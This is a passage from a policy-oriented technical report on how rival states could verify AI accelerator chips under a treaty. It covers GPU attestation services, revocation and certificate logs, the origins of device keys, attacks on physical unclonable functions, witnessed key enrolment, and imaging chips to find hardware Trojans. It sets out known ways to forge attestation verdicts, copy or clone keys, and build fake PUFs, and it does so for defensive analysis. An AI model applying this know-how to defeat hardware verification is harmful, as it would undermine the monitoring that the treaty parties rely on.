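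Either way, software on the GPU's server collects the chip's report and certificates. On the NRAS route, the software sends this evidence to NVIDIA's cloud. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS, the service compares the evidence with reference values and returns a signed token. The token contains results for each GPU, such as whether the nonce matched and the debugging features were off.

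On the local route, the verifier's own software makes the comparison. It still uses two other NVIDIA services, which NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists among the components. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service distributes manifests, which are signed files of reference values. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

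| What the check needs | Who supplies it with NRAS | Who supplies it with a local check |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, but the verifier stores its own copy |
| Revocation status | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Final judgment | NVIDIA | The verifier |

The manifests have their own chain of certificates, and Gu and colleagues found that the local verifier stores a second NVIDIA root for them. The same process that builds the GPU's drivers and start-up firmware also produces the reference values, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the RIM service.

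NVIDIA writes the local software too, but has published its verification tools under an open-source licence, so a state can read the code or write its own version. NVIDIA deprecated its older Python toolkit in March 2026, with support ending on 15 September 2026. The replacement, written in C++, checks GPUs locally by default and lets users add their own rules for what counts as a pass.

NVIDIA still recommends its cloud service, NRAS, in a page titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That label makes sense for a cloud customer, whose own machines may be easier to break into than NVIDIA's. A rival state, however, would suspect NVIDIA among others. NRAS runs in an attested enclave (another name for a trusted execution environment), but a state that checked the enclave would then have to trust the maker of its hardware.

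### Falsifying a verdict

NVIDIA could use NRAS to sign a false verdict, either passing a chip that failed or failing one that passed. A false fail might be as useful as a false pass, since a government could use it to accuse a rival of cheating. A verifier that keeps only the token cannot detect either, but one that also keeps the chip's original report can rerun the check locally and show that the verdict was false. Even occasional local checks would therefore discourage NVIDIA from issuing false verdicts.

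An honest vendor can also change its verdict on the same evidence by revising its policy. NVIDIA's *Releases* page for NRAS records that the service used to pass GPUs running certain pre-release drivers, although NVIDIA had put the certificates for those drivers' reference values on hold. On 5 December 2024 it began to fail them unless the user opted in. The change was sensible, but under a treaty the two governments would need to set that policy.

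According to Secret Network's *Trust Model*, which describes a blockchain project's verification software, NVIDIA also does not publish the root certificate behind the keys that sign NRAS tokens. The software therefore downloads those keys over an ordinary encrypted web connection and accepts the keys it receives. An attacker who could impersonate NVIDIA's website could supply false keys and forge verdicts. A local check avoids this risk because it needs no token from NVIDIA.

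NVIDIA could still influence a local result by giving one verifier a false manifest or a false revocation answer. Both are signed, so the verifier can keep them and compare them with what other users received. NVIDIA would struggle to explain why two customers had different reference values for the same firmware.

### Watching and refusing

Even with a basic local check, NVIDIA learns which chip someone is checking, and when, because each query to the OCSP service contains a certificate's serial number. NVIDIA can also refuse to answer.

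NVIDIA discloses that it collects users' IP addresses, each GPU's unique identity and the certificates that identify it. It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them, but gives no time limit. The terms for the free version, which NVIDIA (2025) last modified in January 2025, also list the device's "unique identity key pair", which, read literally, would include the private key. The wording is probably careless, since the private key is supposed to stay inside the chip, but a suspicious government would want it corrected.

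Over time these records could become an inventory of working GPUs. If the requests come from the data centre, the IP addresses also show roughly where the chips are, which was one of China's concerns about the H20. If the requests come from the verifier's own capital, NVIDIA learns only which chips the verifier is checking. A court or intelligence agency could demand the records in either case.

Access to the services also depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need a key tied to an NVIDIA account, and that it would slow requests without one. As of June 2026 the key was still optional for GPU checks through Intel's attestation service, but Intel (2026) strongly recommends one because NVIDIA may otherwise slow requests. The free tier has no service guarantee and is only for internal testing and research. Inspecting a rival's data centres would presumably require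 a paid licence, which NVIDIA could cancel or the US government could forbid.

To keep the vendor from watching or refusing its requests, the verifier has to download the manifests and revocation answers in advance. NVIDIA sells software for this called Trust Outpost, which *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as a local store of RIM and OCSP data for sites that are cut off from the internet or have strict rules about where data may go. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. A state could also build its own store, since NVIDIA's new toolkit can read manifests from an ordinary folder.

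If the verifier stores all the data it needs locally, NVIDIA no longer sees individual checks and can't block them until that data expires. But NVIDIA still decides which devices and firmware are genuine. The 2,000 invented GPUs described earlier would pass a local check just as they pass NRAS, because their certificates lead to the same root.

### When the revocation data are out of date

Storing the data locally creates a risk that the verifier will accept a key whose certificate has been revoked. Suppose a thief copies a chip's key on 1 March, and NVIDIA discovers the theft and revokes the certificate on 10 March. A verifier that queries NVIDIA directly will reject the key within about a day, but one at an isolated site that receives new data on the first of each month will accept it until 1 April, 22 days after the revocation.

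NVIDIA's format limits how long a verifier can reuse a saved answer, if the verifier obeys the limit. In the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the answer is valid for exactly 24 hours. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* page states that the toolkit will not keep a saved answer beyond that time. An isolated site must therefore receive fresh answers every day, or override the limit and accept older ones.

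A verifier can optionally include a new nonce in a fresh query, but a stored answer predates that nonce and so cannot contain it. Anyone who controls the store can therefore withhold the latest data and supply older data instead. For this reason, *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user's feature request, asks NVIDIA to recommend how often to refresh stored data and who should control it. Under a treaty, the verifier should control the stored data, even if the store is in the prover's building.

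The two states would also have to agree on a maximum age for the data, after which a chip counts as unverified. A short limit protects the verifier from stolen keys, but makes it easier for someone to disrupt the agreement by blocking deliveries. Waiting for certificates to expire is not an alternative for these GPUs. In Intel's sample results for two Blackwell chips, the device certificates expire on 31 December 9999.

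Revocation answers could be more useful if they also showed whether the authority had issued the certificate. The OCSP standard lets an authority answer "good" for any certificate it has not revoked, even one it has no record of issuing, so a forged certificate can pass the check. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created hundreds of false certificates for websites, including Google's. The web industry later barred authorities from answering "good" for certificates they had never issued.

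NVIDIA's documentation lists three answers, "good", "revoked" and "unknown", but doesn't specify which one the service gives for a certificate that was never issued. If the service answered "unknown" for every device missing from NVIDIA's manufacturing records, a thief with a provisioning key would also have to alter those records to get a forged device accepted. This check would not stop a forgery that NVIDIA itself had ordered.

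### What changed when Intel gave up the final judgment

Intel has already moved from central to local checking. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, create small enclaves inside a processor. Intel explains in its guidance on security updates that a verifier originally sent the enclave's signed report to the Intel Attestation Service, which evaluated it and returned the result. Under this method, called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), each processor signed with a key that belonged to a large group, so its signature did not reveal which processor had produced it.

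Intel later offered Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), in which the processor signs with a key that has its own certificate. The verifier downloads certificates, revocation lists and information about security updates from Intel, then checks the report on its own. Intel told a forum user that its central service would not check these reports, and that anyone relying on them had to build their own checking service from DCAP's components.

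The change took several years. Intel's 2021 server processors, the third generation of Xeon Scalable, supported only DCAP. Intel said this was mainly because data-centre customers preferred a method that gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. Intel restricted access to the test version of the old service on 29 September 2024, according to its *End of Life Announcement*, and closed the whole service on 2 April 2025.

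DCAP reveals more about the processor, because its certificate distinguishes one machine from another. Armin regarded this as a loss of privacy. It would be an advantage for a treaty, since a verifier must be able to tell chips apart to count them.

Everyone else's judgment still depends on facts that Intel supplies. One of Intel's signing certificates, issued on 21 May 2018, was due to expire on 21 May 2025. Kimura, a developer at the blockchain company Datachain, asked Intel whether a replacement would arrive in time, because his company's system strictly checked expiry dates. Intel issued one, but until then users could only wait or plan to relax their checks. Intel also decides how users download the data. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, the Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel announced that two older versions of the download service would close on 30 April 2026, six months later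 than planned.

Intel's customers gained the ability to check attestations locally because they wanted reliability and control, and Intel lost little by agreeing. Commercial pressure is less likely to produce an alternative to the manufacturer's root of trust. A bank that buys Intel processors usually trusts Intel to confirm that they are genuine, so it has little reason to pay someone else to confirm it.

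### Adding another company

A verifier could ask a third party to judge the evidence. Intel sells such a service, Intel Trust Authority, which can check an Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPUs attached to it in a single request. By default, though, Intel judges only the processor. It forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS, checks the certificate on NVIDIA's reply, and copies that reply into its own signed token. In Intel's sample token, the results for each GPU still list NRAS as the issuer.

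This arrangement adds another company but no independent check of the GPU. It also adds a point of failure, because Intel Trust Authority issues no token if NRAS is unavailable. After a long delay, the nonce may expire and the user has to start again. Each request covers at most eight GPUs, so checking 10,000 takes at least 1,250 requests, and an outage at NVIDIA would stop all of them.

Intel now offers an optional local verifier that makes the comparison without sending the evidence to NRAS. Intel then makes the final judgment, but the manifests and revocation answers still come from NVIDIA. A Chinese verifier using this option would be relying on two American companies.

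Smaller companies face the same limits. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces a tool meant to help protect AI systems from threats that include nation-states. The tool collects evidence from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's attestation service, NRAS. That may be reasonable protection against a foreign state that attacks the data centre, but not against a government that can give NVIDIA orders.

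A more useful third party would have its own evidence about the chips. An international inspectorate, for example, could keep the verifier's list of accepted chips.

### Reference values that both states compute

Rival states could compute the reference values together instead of getting them from NVIDIA, as Baker and colleagues propose. This would be easy if the values were simply hashes of files. Both states would obtain the firmware, hash it on their own computers, and compare the results. They would then sign a joint list, and the verifier would accept only firmware on it.

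A joint list would give each state a veto over new firmware without any change to the chip. The GPU would still run only firmware that NVIDIA had signed, but a new version would fail the treaty check until both governments had approved it. NVIDIA could no longer give one customer an altered version unnoticed. But security fixes would be slower, since a data centre that installed an urgent update would appear to be breaking the agreement until the update was added to the list.

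However, many of the values are not hashes of files. NVIDIA lists six kinds of measured component, which include firmware and driver code but also hardware settings, the state of the chip during start-up, and settings that can change while it runs. To predict these values, the two states would have to know what a compliant chip does at each step, so the proposal relies on emulating the start-up.

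An accurate emulator would need detailed specifications that NVIDIA keeps private. Even experienced users have trouble finding out what the existing measurements cover. For example, one thread on NVIDIA's developer forum is titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A wiki page of the IETF, the standards body that published RFC 9334, examines a much simpler manifest for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card. It contains only five values, four of them hashes. NVIDIA had not documented the fifth for that product, so the page explains it using the documentation for BlueField-3.

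The states could instead start several chips in their own laboratories and record the values the chips report. This would be quicker, and would show whether NVIDIA's published values match those of ordinary chips. But a chip designed to report false values would also report them in the laboratory, and both states would then sign them. The emulator is worth the extra work because its values don't come from the chip under suspicion.

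The states would also have to read the firmware before approving it, and NVIDIA distributes much of it in closed or encrypted form.

### A public log of certificates and firmware

An easier remedy would require NVIDIA to record every device certificate and every manifest in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Certificate Transparency already does this for website certificates. Google engineers proposed it after the DigiNotar attack, and Chrome has required it for all new certificates since 2018.

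The log hashes every entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root. For two neighbouring hashes *a* and *b*:

parent = H(*a*, *b*)

To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. A log of *n* entries has about log₂ *n* levels, so a proof for a log of 2 million GPU certificates needs 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each. The operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in their original order.

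An operator might still show one version of the log to the United States and another to China. To prevent this, both states would keep a complete copy and compare root hashes. If the operator had signed two different roots for logs of the same length, those signatures would prove that it had cheated.

Certificate Transparency has caught mistakes. In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that the security company Symantec had issued without Google requesting it. Symantec called it a test, but investigators later found many more unrequested certificates, and browsers eventually stopped trusting the company's certificates.

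This success would be hard to repeat with GPUs. Google recognised the false certificate because it knew which certificates it had requested for its own name. Nobody is in the same position for a GPU's serial number, so an invented chip would look like any other entry in the log. Inspectors could detect invented chips from the total, but only if they had counted the real ones at the factory. In the earlier example, they would find 12,000 certificates for 10,000 GPUs. NVIDIA might claim that the extra 2,000 chips were defective, and the inspectors would then have to ask to see the scrapped chips.

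Chips made before the log began are harder to handle. NVIDIA would have to add their certificates from its own records, and could include false ones. The states would need to compare those older entries with chips they had physically found.

A log of manifests would be easier to start. According to the IETF page, in April 2025 anyone could download a list of NVIDIA's manifests, and the service supplied a hash and a last-updated date with each file. Two states could save the whole collection every day. They would discover if NVIDIA replaced a file under the same name, or sent one of them a version the other had not received. They might also refuse any manifest that had been public for less than, say, two weeks, to give researchers time to examine the new firmware.

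However, researchers can do little with a hash alone. Apple publishes both the server software and a log of its hashes for Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from iPhones and other devices, so outsiders can inspect the code the servers are supposed to run. NVIDIA would have to release readable firmware to offer the same assurance. Otherwise it could give every customer the same firmware with a hidden function, and the hashes would still match the log.

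Nor can a log expose a copied key, since the copy needs no certificate of its own.

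## Can a chip hold a key that nobody else ever knew?

Anyone with a copy of a chip's device key can make the same signatures as the chip, so a verifier cannot use certificates, revocation lists or public logs to tell the two apart. Whether a copy exists depends largely on how the chip got its key. A manufacturer can generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, have the chip generate the key and store it in fuses, or use a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives the key from variations in the silicon each time the chip starts.

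### Three origins for a device key

In key injection, a machine at the factory generates each key and writes it into a chip. Flashbots cites the provisioning secret in Intel's SGX processors as an example. Anyone who runs the machine or breaks into it can keep a copy of the key, so Flashbots rejects the method. The factory may erase its copies, and it could let inspectors watch, but nothing about the finished chip shows whether it erased them.

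A chip can make its own key from electrical noise, using a circuit called a true random number generator, and burn the key into its fuses. According to Flashbots, Apple does this in the Secure Enclave, a security processor that its Private Cloud Compute servers also use. Flashbots suggests wiring the key storage only to the generator, so that no other part of the chip could write a key there. The generator would be allowed to write the key only after the manufacturer had disabled every other way of reading the generator. Packaging and testing may give as many as ten parties access to a chip before it reaches its buyer, and any of them could use a test connection that was still open.

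Knowing that a key is in a chip's fuses doesn't tell you where the key came from. The H100's identity key would be in its fuses whether the GPU generated the key or NVIDIA copied it in.

With a PUF, the chip stores no key while it is switched off. If the PUF is genuine, the manufacturer doesn't choose the key either.

| Origin of the key | Who could hold a copy | What a verifier could observe |
|---|---|---|
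| Injected at the factory | Whoever generated, stored or transported the key | The factory's procedures, if it admits inspectors |
| Generated on the chip and fused | A designer who rigged the generator, or someone who read the key through a test connection or from the fuses | The moment of generation, and samples of the generator's output |
| Derived from a PUF | A designer who faked the PUF, or someone who read its raw output | The data stored to correct errors, and raw output from sample chips |

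A remote verifier sees only a public key and valid signatures in all three cases. To learn more, it needs access to the factory, the design or some of the chips.

### From a start-up pattern to a stable key

Most PUFs in commercial products use SRAM, a fast memory that nearly all digital chips contain. An SRAM cell is a loop of two inverters (circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa) that can settle into either of two states. The two inverters are never exactly identical, so most cells tend to settle into the same state each time the power comes on. Thousands of cells together produce a pattern of 1s and 0s that nobody chose and that differs from chip to chip.

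Some cells are so evenly balanced that their starting values are random. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) explains that no two readings of the same memory are exactly alike. A signing key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the usual solution is a fuzzy extractor, a procedure that recovers an exact key from an inexact reading.

*SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) sets out a common version. At enrolment, the system picks a random codeword, a string with enough built-in repetition to survive some errors, and combines it with the start-up pattern:

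helper data = codeword ⊕ pattern

The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The chip keeps the helper data in ordinary memory. At each later start it takes a new reading and computes:

noisy codeword = helper data ⊕ new pattern

The noisy codeword differs from the original wherever the new pattern differs from the old one. The error-correcting code removes these differences, so the chip recovers both the original codeword and the original pattern. The chip then turns the recovered secret into a key, usually by hashing it.

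Suppose seven cells start as 1011001 and the system uses them to protect a single secret bit, 1, by repeating it seven times. The helper data is 1111111 ⊕ 1011001 = 0100110. At the next start the third cell flips, giving 1001001. Combining this with the helper data gives 1101111, and a majority vote recovers the 1. Someone who reads the helper data learns that the pattern was either 1011001 or 0100110. If each cell's usual starting value was equally likely to be 1 or 0, they cannot tell which pattern it was, so they learn nothing about the secret bit.

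Seven repetitions sound generous, but they are not enough for a noisy memory. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of an error, independent of the others, the vote fails when four or more of the seven are wrong:

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027

That is a 0.27 per cent chance of failure for each secret bit. Recovering a 256-bit key requires every vote to succeed, which happens with probability 0.9973²⁵⁶, or about 50 per cent, so the chip would fail to recover its key about half the times it started.

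| Repetitions | Cells for a 256-bit key | Chance that one bit fails | Chance that the key fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,792 | 0.27% | 50% |
| 15 | 3,840 | 0.0034% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 6,400 | 0.000016% | 0.004% |

Even with 15 repetitions, about 86 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre would fail to recover their keys each time the site restarted. Under a treaty, each failure would be a missing report that the prover had to explain. Designers can use more efficient codes than repetition, or avoid the unreliable cells. The 2025 design selects highly stable cells, leaving so few errors that it needs only a Hamming code, which corrects a single error in each block.

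Any system that derives a key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) has to read the PUF's raw pattern at enrolment, and whoever sees that pattern can compute the key. In *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019), a server computes the helper data from the raw pattern, so the server could keep a copy of it. In *Physical Unclonable Function-based Key Sharing for IoT Security* (2018), fuses destroy the read-out connection, but only after the designers have obtained the PUF's output. These designs protect the key from later attackers but not from the people who enrolled the chip.

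A chip could avoid this exposure by computing its own helper data and releasing only the public key. An AI chip has ample computing power to do this. But the firmware should also be unable to read the raw pattern. In the 2026 temperature study, firmware reads the pattern early in start-up. If an attestation chip worked that way, whoever signed its firmware could release an update that copied the pattern out.

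### PUFs that answer questions

Some PUFs return a response to an input, called a challenge, instead of producing a key. The response depends on the chip's own irregularities. Researchers call these strong PUFs and the key-deriving kind weak PUFs, although a strong PUF isn't necessarily more secure than a weak one.

A strong PUF might appeal to a treaty verifier because it needs no certificate. An inspector could visit a chip once and record its responses to thousands of random challenges. Later, the verifier would send one of those challenges over the network, check the response against the record, and never use that challenge again. The manufacturer would have no part in the check. However, the method works only if nobody can predict a response without the chip, and the prover, which has the chip, can send it unlimited challenges.

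The arbiter PUF shows why this is a problem. Two electrical signals race through a series of stages, and each bit of the challenge determines whether they cross over at one stage. A circuit at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. With 128 stages there are 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, far too many to record. But because the delays add up, a model can describe the whole circuit with only 129 numbers.

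In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues showed that a computer could learn these numbers from examples. They simulated arbiter PUFs with randomly chosen delays, trained a standard machine-learning method on some of the responses, and tested it on 10,000 new challenges. They also tried stronger designs, in which several arbiter PUFs run in parallel and the output depends on whether an odd or even number of them return a 1. All times below are for one core of a desktop computer that cost less than €1,000.

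| Simulated PUF | Responses used for training | Correct predictions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter PUF, 64 stages | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| One arbiter PUF, 128 stages | 39,200 | 99.9% | 2.1 seconds |
| Six combined, 64 stages | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| Five combined, 128 stages | 500,000 | 99% | 16.6 hours |
| Five combined, 128 stages, each with a different challenge | 1,000,000 | 99% | 267 days |

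Such PUFs typically run at a few megahertz, so an operator could collect 39,200 responses in a fraction of a second. The model could then produce responses on an ordinary server, and might be more consistent than the real circuit. Rührmair and colleagues took a 64-stage arbiter PUF to be about 95 per cent reliable when its temperature and voltage vary, and their best models were well above 95 per cent accurate.

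Combining more circuits slows the attacker down, but it also makes the PUF less reliable. If each circuit repeats its usual answer 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, five combined circuits will do so only about 80 per cent of the time, and eight about 72 per cent. Rührmair and colleagues acknowledged that a design with eight circuits of 512 stages was still beyond these attacks in 2010, and they warned against concluding that every strong PUF was insecure.

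*PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, 2013) reports that the attack, using more than four million responses from real chips, gave results very close to those from simulation. Real circuits are noisier than simulated ones, but the team had already found that the attack tolerated false responses in its training data if it had three or four times as many examples.

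Researchers keep proposing new PUF designs and finding new ways to attack them. The Interpose PUF was proposed in 2018 to resist machine learning, and in 2020 a group that included some of its designers showed how to model it. *A novel reliability attack of Physical Unclonable Functions* (2024) describes another attack that exploits how consistently a PUF responds to a repeated challenge. On the design side, *Designing a Photonic Physically Unclonable Function Having Resilience to Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) replaces electrical signals with light, and *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) proposes a common way to judge claims that a PUF resists machine learning. A PUF design may stay secure for only a few years, so an agreement meant to last for decades shouldn't depend on one.

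These results don't apply to an SRAM PUF used for attestation. It has only one response, which never leaves the chip, so an attacker has no data to train a model on. Flashbots warns against applying the literature on breaking strong PUFs to the weak PUFs that a device key needs.

### How an SRAM PUF was cloned

An attacker who can open the chip may also be able to clone its PUF. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) physically altered a second chip so that its memory started up with the same pattern as their target's. They believed this was the first physical clone of a PUF. Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) reported in *Invasive PUF Analysis* that the clone's memory still worked normally.

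An attacker would not need to make the second chip to defeat attestation. A remote verifier receives only signatures, so an attacker who had read the pattern and the helper data could compute the key and use it on a laptop. The important result for attestation is therefore that the team could read the pattern.

*Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014), by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, found little support in the case of SRAM for an argument that supporters of PUFs often make, that opening a chip to read it would disturb the pattern and so destroy the key. An intruder could remove as much as 99 per cent of a chip's thickness without changing the response. The paper described tamper evidence in PUFs as "generally assumed and seldom verified". It also identified a conflict in the design, because manufacturers who want a key that survives heat, cold and age choose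 circuits that are insensitive to disturbance, which also helps the key survive an intruder's tampering.

Error correction adds to the conflict because it fixes errors whether noise or an intruder caused them. With 25 repetitions, the chip recovers a bit even if 12 of its 25 cells are wrong.

The team worked on microcontrollers, including one made with a 180-nanometre process. Leading AI chips have far smaller features, so the experiments do not show that anyone could read a PUF in a GPU. The results still show that "unclonable" describes an aim, and that a verifier should ask for tests on the particular chip. PUFs that cover a whole enclosure respond to tampering differently and belong with the physical defences.

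### A circuit that only claims to be a PUF

So far the PUF has been genuine and the attacker an outsider. A dishonest designer has a much easier method, which is to leave the PUF out. The chip could contain a master secret *m*, the same in every unit, and compute:

false pattern = F(*m*, serial number)

Here F is a one-way function. Each chip would produce a different pattern, and the patterns would look random to anyone who didn't know *m*. The designer could flip a few bits each time the chip started to imitate noise, and more when the chip was hot. Anyone with *m* and a list of serial numbers could then compute every chip's secret and, with the chip's helper data, its key. In 2013 Ulrich Rührmair and Marten van Dijk called dishonest PUFs of this kind "bad PUFs".

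No test of the chip's output can reliably expose the fraud. A verifier can check that the patterns differ between chips and contain about as many 1s as 0s, but false patterns would pass both checks. The verifier has to examine the circuit to confirm that the pattern comes from the memory cells.

The same trick works against a chip that generates its own key. Flashbots prefers to combine a random number generator with a PUF, partly because a verifier can sample the generator's output and check its distribution. Sampling would detect a broken generator, but not one rigged to compute its numbers from a secret, as Dual_EC_DRBG may have been.

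A factory could also weaken a genuine PUF instead of replacing it. Flashbots thinks that small changes to the silicon's chemical treatment, made to reduce a PUF's randomness, may be among the hardest alterations to detect with infrared imaging. Suppose the factory made 90 per cent of the cells start as 1, and the chip used the seven-cell code from the earlier example. Someone who read the helper data could guess each secret bit correctly 99.73 per cent of the time and the whole 256-bit key about half the time. An inspector might notice this bias, because each group of seven bits in the helper data would be mostly 1s or mostly 0s. But the helper data would look normal if the factory instead set each cell's preference from a secret list.

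Even with a perfect PUF, someone must record which public key came from which genuine chip, and that person can falsify the record without learning anything about the chip's secret. PUFs therefore change what the factory has to keep secret, but the verifier must still trust whoever keeps the record.

### Enrolling a key in front of witnesses

Witnessed enrolment is the most promising remedy for a false list. Inspectors from both states test each new key and certify it, as they would under the two-certificate rule for jointly designed processors. The test shows that the device in front of them could use the private key at that moment, but it doesn't rule out that other devices could use it too.

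If a chip generates its key in front of the inspectors, after packaging and testing, nobody who handled the chip earlier can have read the key. Flashbots sees this as an advantage of random number generators over PUFs, since a PUF's pattern exists from the day the factory makes the chip. Choosing a new codeword in front of the inspectors would not help, because anyone who already knew the pattern could combine it with the new helper data and recover the codeword.

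Timing gives no protection against a rigged generator, but the inspectors can contribute their own randomness. Let G be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The enrolment could then run as follows.

1. The chip chooses a secret number *c*, the American inspector chooses *a*, and the Chinese inspector chooses *b*. Each computes a public share, *c*G, *a*G or *b*G, and publishes a hash of it.
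2. Once all three hashes are public, the chip and the inspectors reveal the shares. Nobody can now change a share to cancel out the others.
3. Each inspector enters their secret number into the chip with their own equipment and then erases it.
4. The chip uses *a* + *b* + *c* as its private key and signs a random number from each inspector.

The inspectors can work out the public key for themselves:

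public key = *a*G + *b*G + *c*G = (*a* + *b* + *c*)G

If the chip ignored an inspector's number, its signatures would not match this key. A designer who had rigged the generator would know *c*, and the designer's government might supply *a*, but they would still need *b*. Other countries could add numbers too, and even one honest participant who erased their number would keep everyone else from computing the key. Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues used a related method in *True2F*, a 2019 design for the small devices people use to log in to websites.

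This is a much stronger guarantee than watching a chip announce a key, but it covers only enrolment. A rigged chip could leak the key afterwards, for example by hiding it in the random numbers that many signature schemes use. To prevent this, True2F has the user's computer help choose those numbers, and a treaty device would need a similar safeguard. The chip must also store the combined key safely. If it encrypted the key with the output of a fake PUF, the designer could decrypt it after reading the chip's memory.

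Witnesses can be careless or corrupt too. Flashbots proposes a public registry in which sellers list each new chip and a random draw assigns it to a verifier, who inspects it and publishes a signed result. To discourage false reports, a second verifier re-inspects some of the chips that pass. Buyers then receive chips at random. The organisers can also include chips that ought to fail. If these make up 3 per cent of a verifier's chips and the verifier approves 100 without looking, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will approve at least one of them and be caught.

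Nobody is known to run such a scheme for AI chips. Flashbots assumes that verifiers can inspect a chip without destroying it, and leaves open how to choose the verifiers and settle disputes. States would probably prefer to appoint their own inspectors, but random assignment and deliberate failures would be just as useful with government inspectors.

The labour looks manageable. At one minute per chip, enrolling 2 million chips would take about 33,000 hours, which four stations working around the clock could finish in a year. Guarding the chips would be harder, because somebody could swap out an enrolled chip before sealing or hold some chips back from the ceremony. The inspectors would need control of the room, a count of everything that entered and left, and reason to believe that each chip matched the approved design.

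Chips already in use can't get the full benefit. Inspectors could add an H100's public key to their own list, but they couldn't find out who had copied the private key before they arrived.

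## Can a finished chip be checked against its design?

Inspectors who watch a chip generate its key still need to know which circuits they are certifying. A hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuit, could leak the key later or make the chip sign false measurements. To detect one, inspectors could compare finished chips with the design that both states approved, but researchers disagree about how well this can work for an AI chip.

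Harack and colleagues know of no way to image all the transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, and they are unsure that even destructive imaging would work on the whole chip. They add that nobody can prove two chips are identical. A state could therefore test dozens of chips, find nothing wrong, and still not know what the others contain.

Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors would have to destroy chips. They propose destroying only a random sample and, to save time, scanning only certain parts, such as the block that holds the keys. They class this as technically ambitious, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears. They still disagree about how much a verifier can learn from a small part of a few chips.

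### Taking a chip apart

A chip's transistors sit in a layer of silicon, and layers of metal wiring connect them. Designers assemble most of the logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job, such as reversing a signal. A layout file records where every cell and wire should go.

1. They open the package and take out the chip.
2. They strip the chip one layer at a time by polishing or etching. This is called delayering.
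3. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and shows details far too small for a light microscope. Software then stitches the pictures together.
4. They line up the result with the layout file and look for differences.
5. They identify the components, trace the wires between them, and rebuild the netlist, the full list of components and connections. This is called circuit extraction.
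6. They compare the netlist with the approved one and look for extra parts that a digital design wouldn't mention.

The industry already uses these methods to investigate faulty chips and to gather evidence in intellectual property lawsuits. To find swapped cells, analysts can remove silicon from the back of the chip until the transistor layer is visible, which saves them from stripping the wiring layer by layer.

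### Why the size of the area matters

An H100 covers about 814 square millimetres. Suppose a microscope records 10 million pixels a second, each 5 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). One layer of the chip would have about 33 trillion pixels and take 38 days to image. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips, and imaging that many would take about ten years. If the microscope imaged only the security block, and that block covered 1 square millimetre, one layer would take 67 minutes and 100 layers would take less than five days.

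Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to speed up the scanning. Analysts could scan several chips at once or use microscopes with many beams. They could also take 100 copies of the chip, strip each to a different depth, and scan all the layers at the same time.

If analysts use a different copy of the chip for each layer, the combined picture shows one layer from each of 100 chips, so it may not match any real chip. If one copy has a Trojan in layer 7 and the analysts use that copy for layer 40, they will miss the Trojan. For finding a rare change to a single layer, destroying 100 chips this way is no better than fully examining one. The method works well for learning what a chip model normally contains, but it assumes that the copies are identical, which Harack and colleagues say nobody can prove.

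Scanning only the security block would not show whether it is a decoy that receives false measurements. The analysts would also have to trace the block's wires into the rest of the chip, at least far enough to determine where its measurements come from and whether anything else can reach its keys.

### A test on real chips

The best public evidence on chip imaging comes from a 2023 study by Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and others in Germany and Belgium. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team had four chips that one member, Thorben Moos, had designed during his doctorate. He couldn't add Trojans to the finished chips, so he altered the design files to differ from them. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

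The researchers found 37 of 40 changes and wrongly flagged about 500 unaltered cells among more than 1.5 million. All three misses were on the chip made with the 28-nanometre process, the most advanced of those tested, where a hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same pictures with a new method. It compared this method with the earlier one on the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip.

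| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
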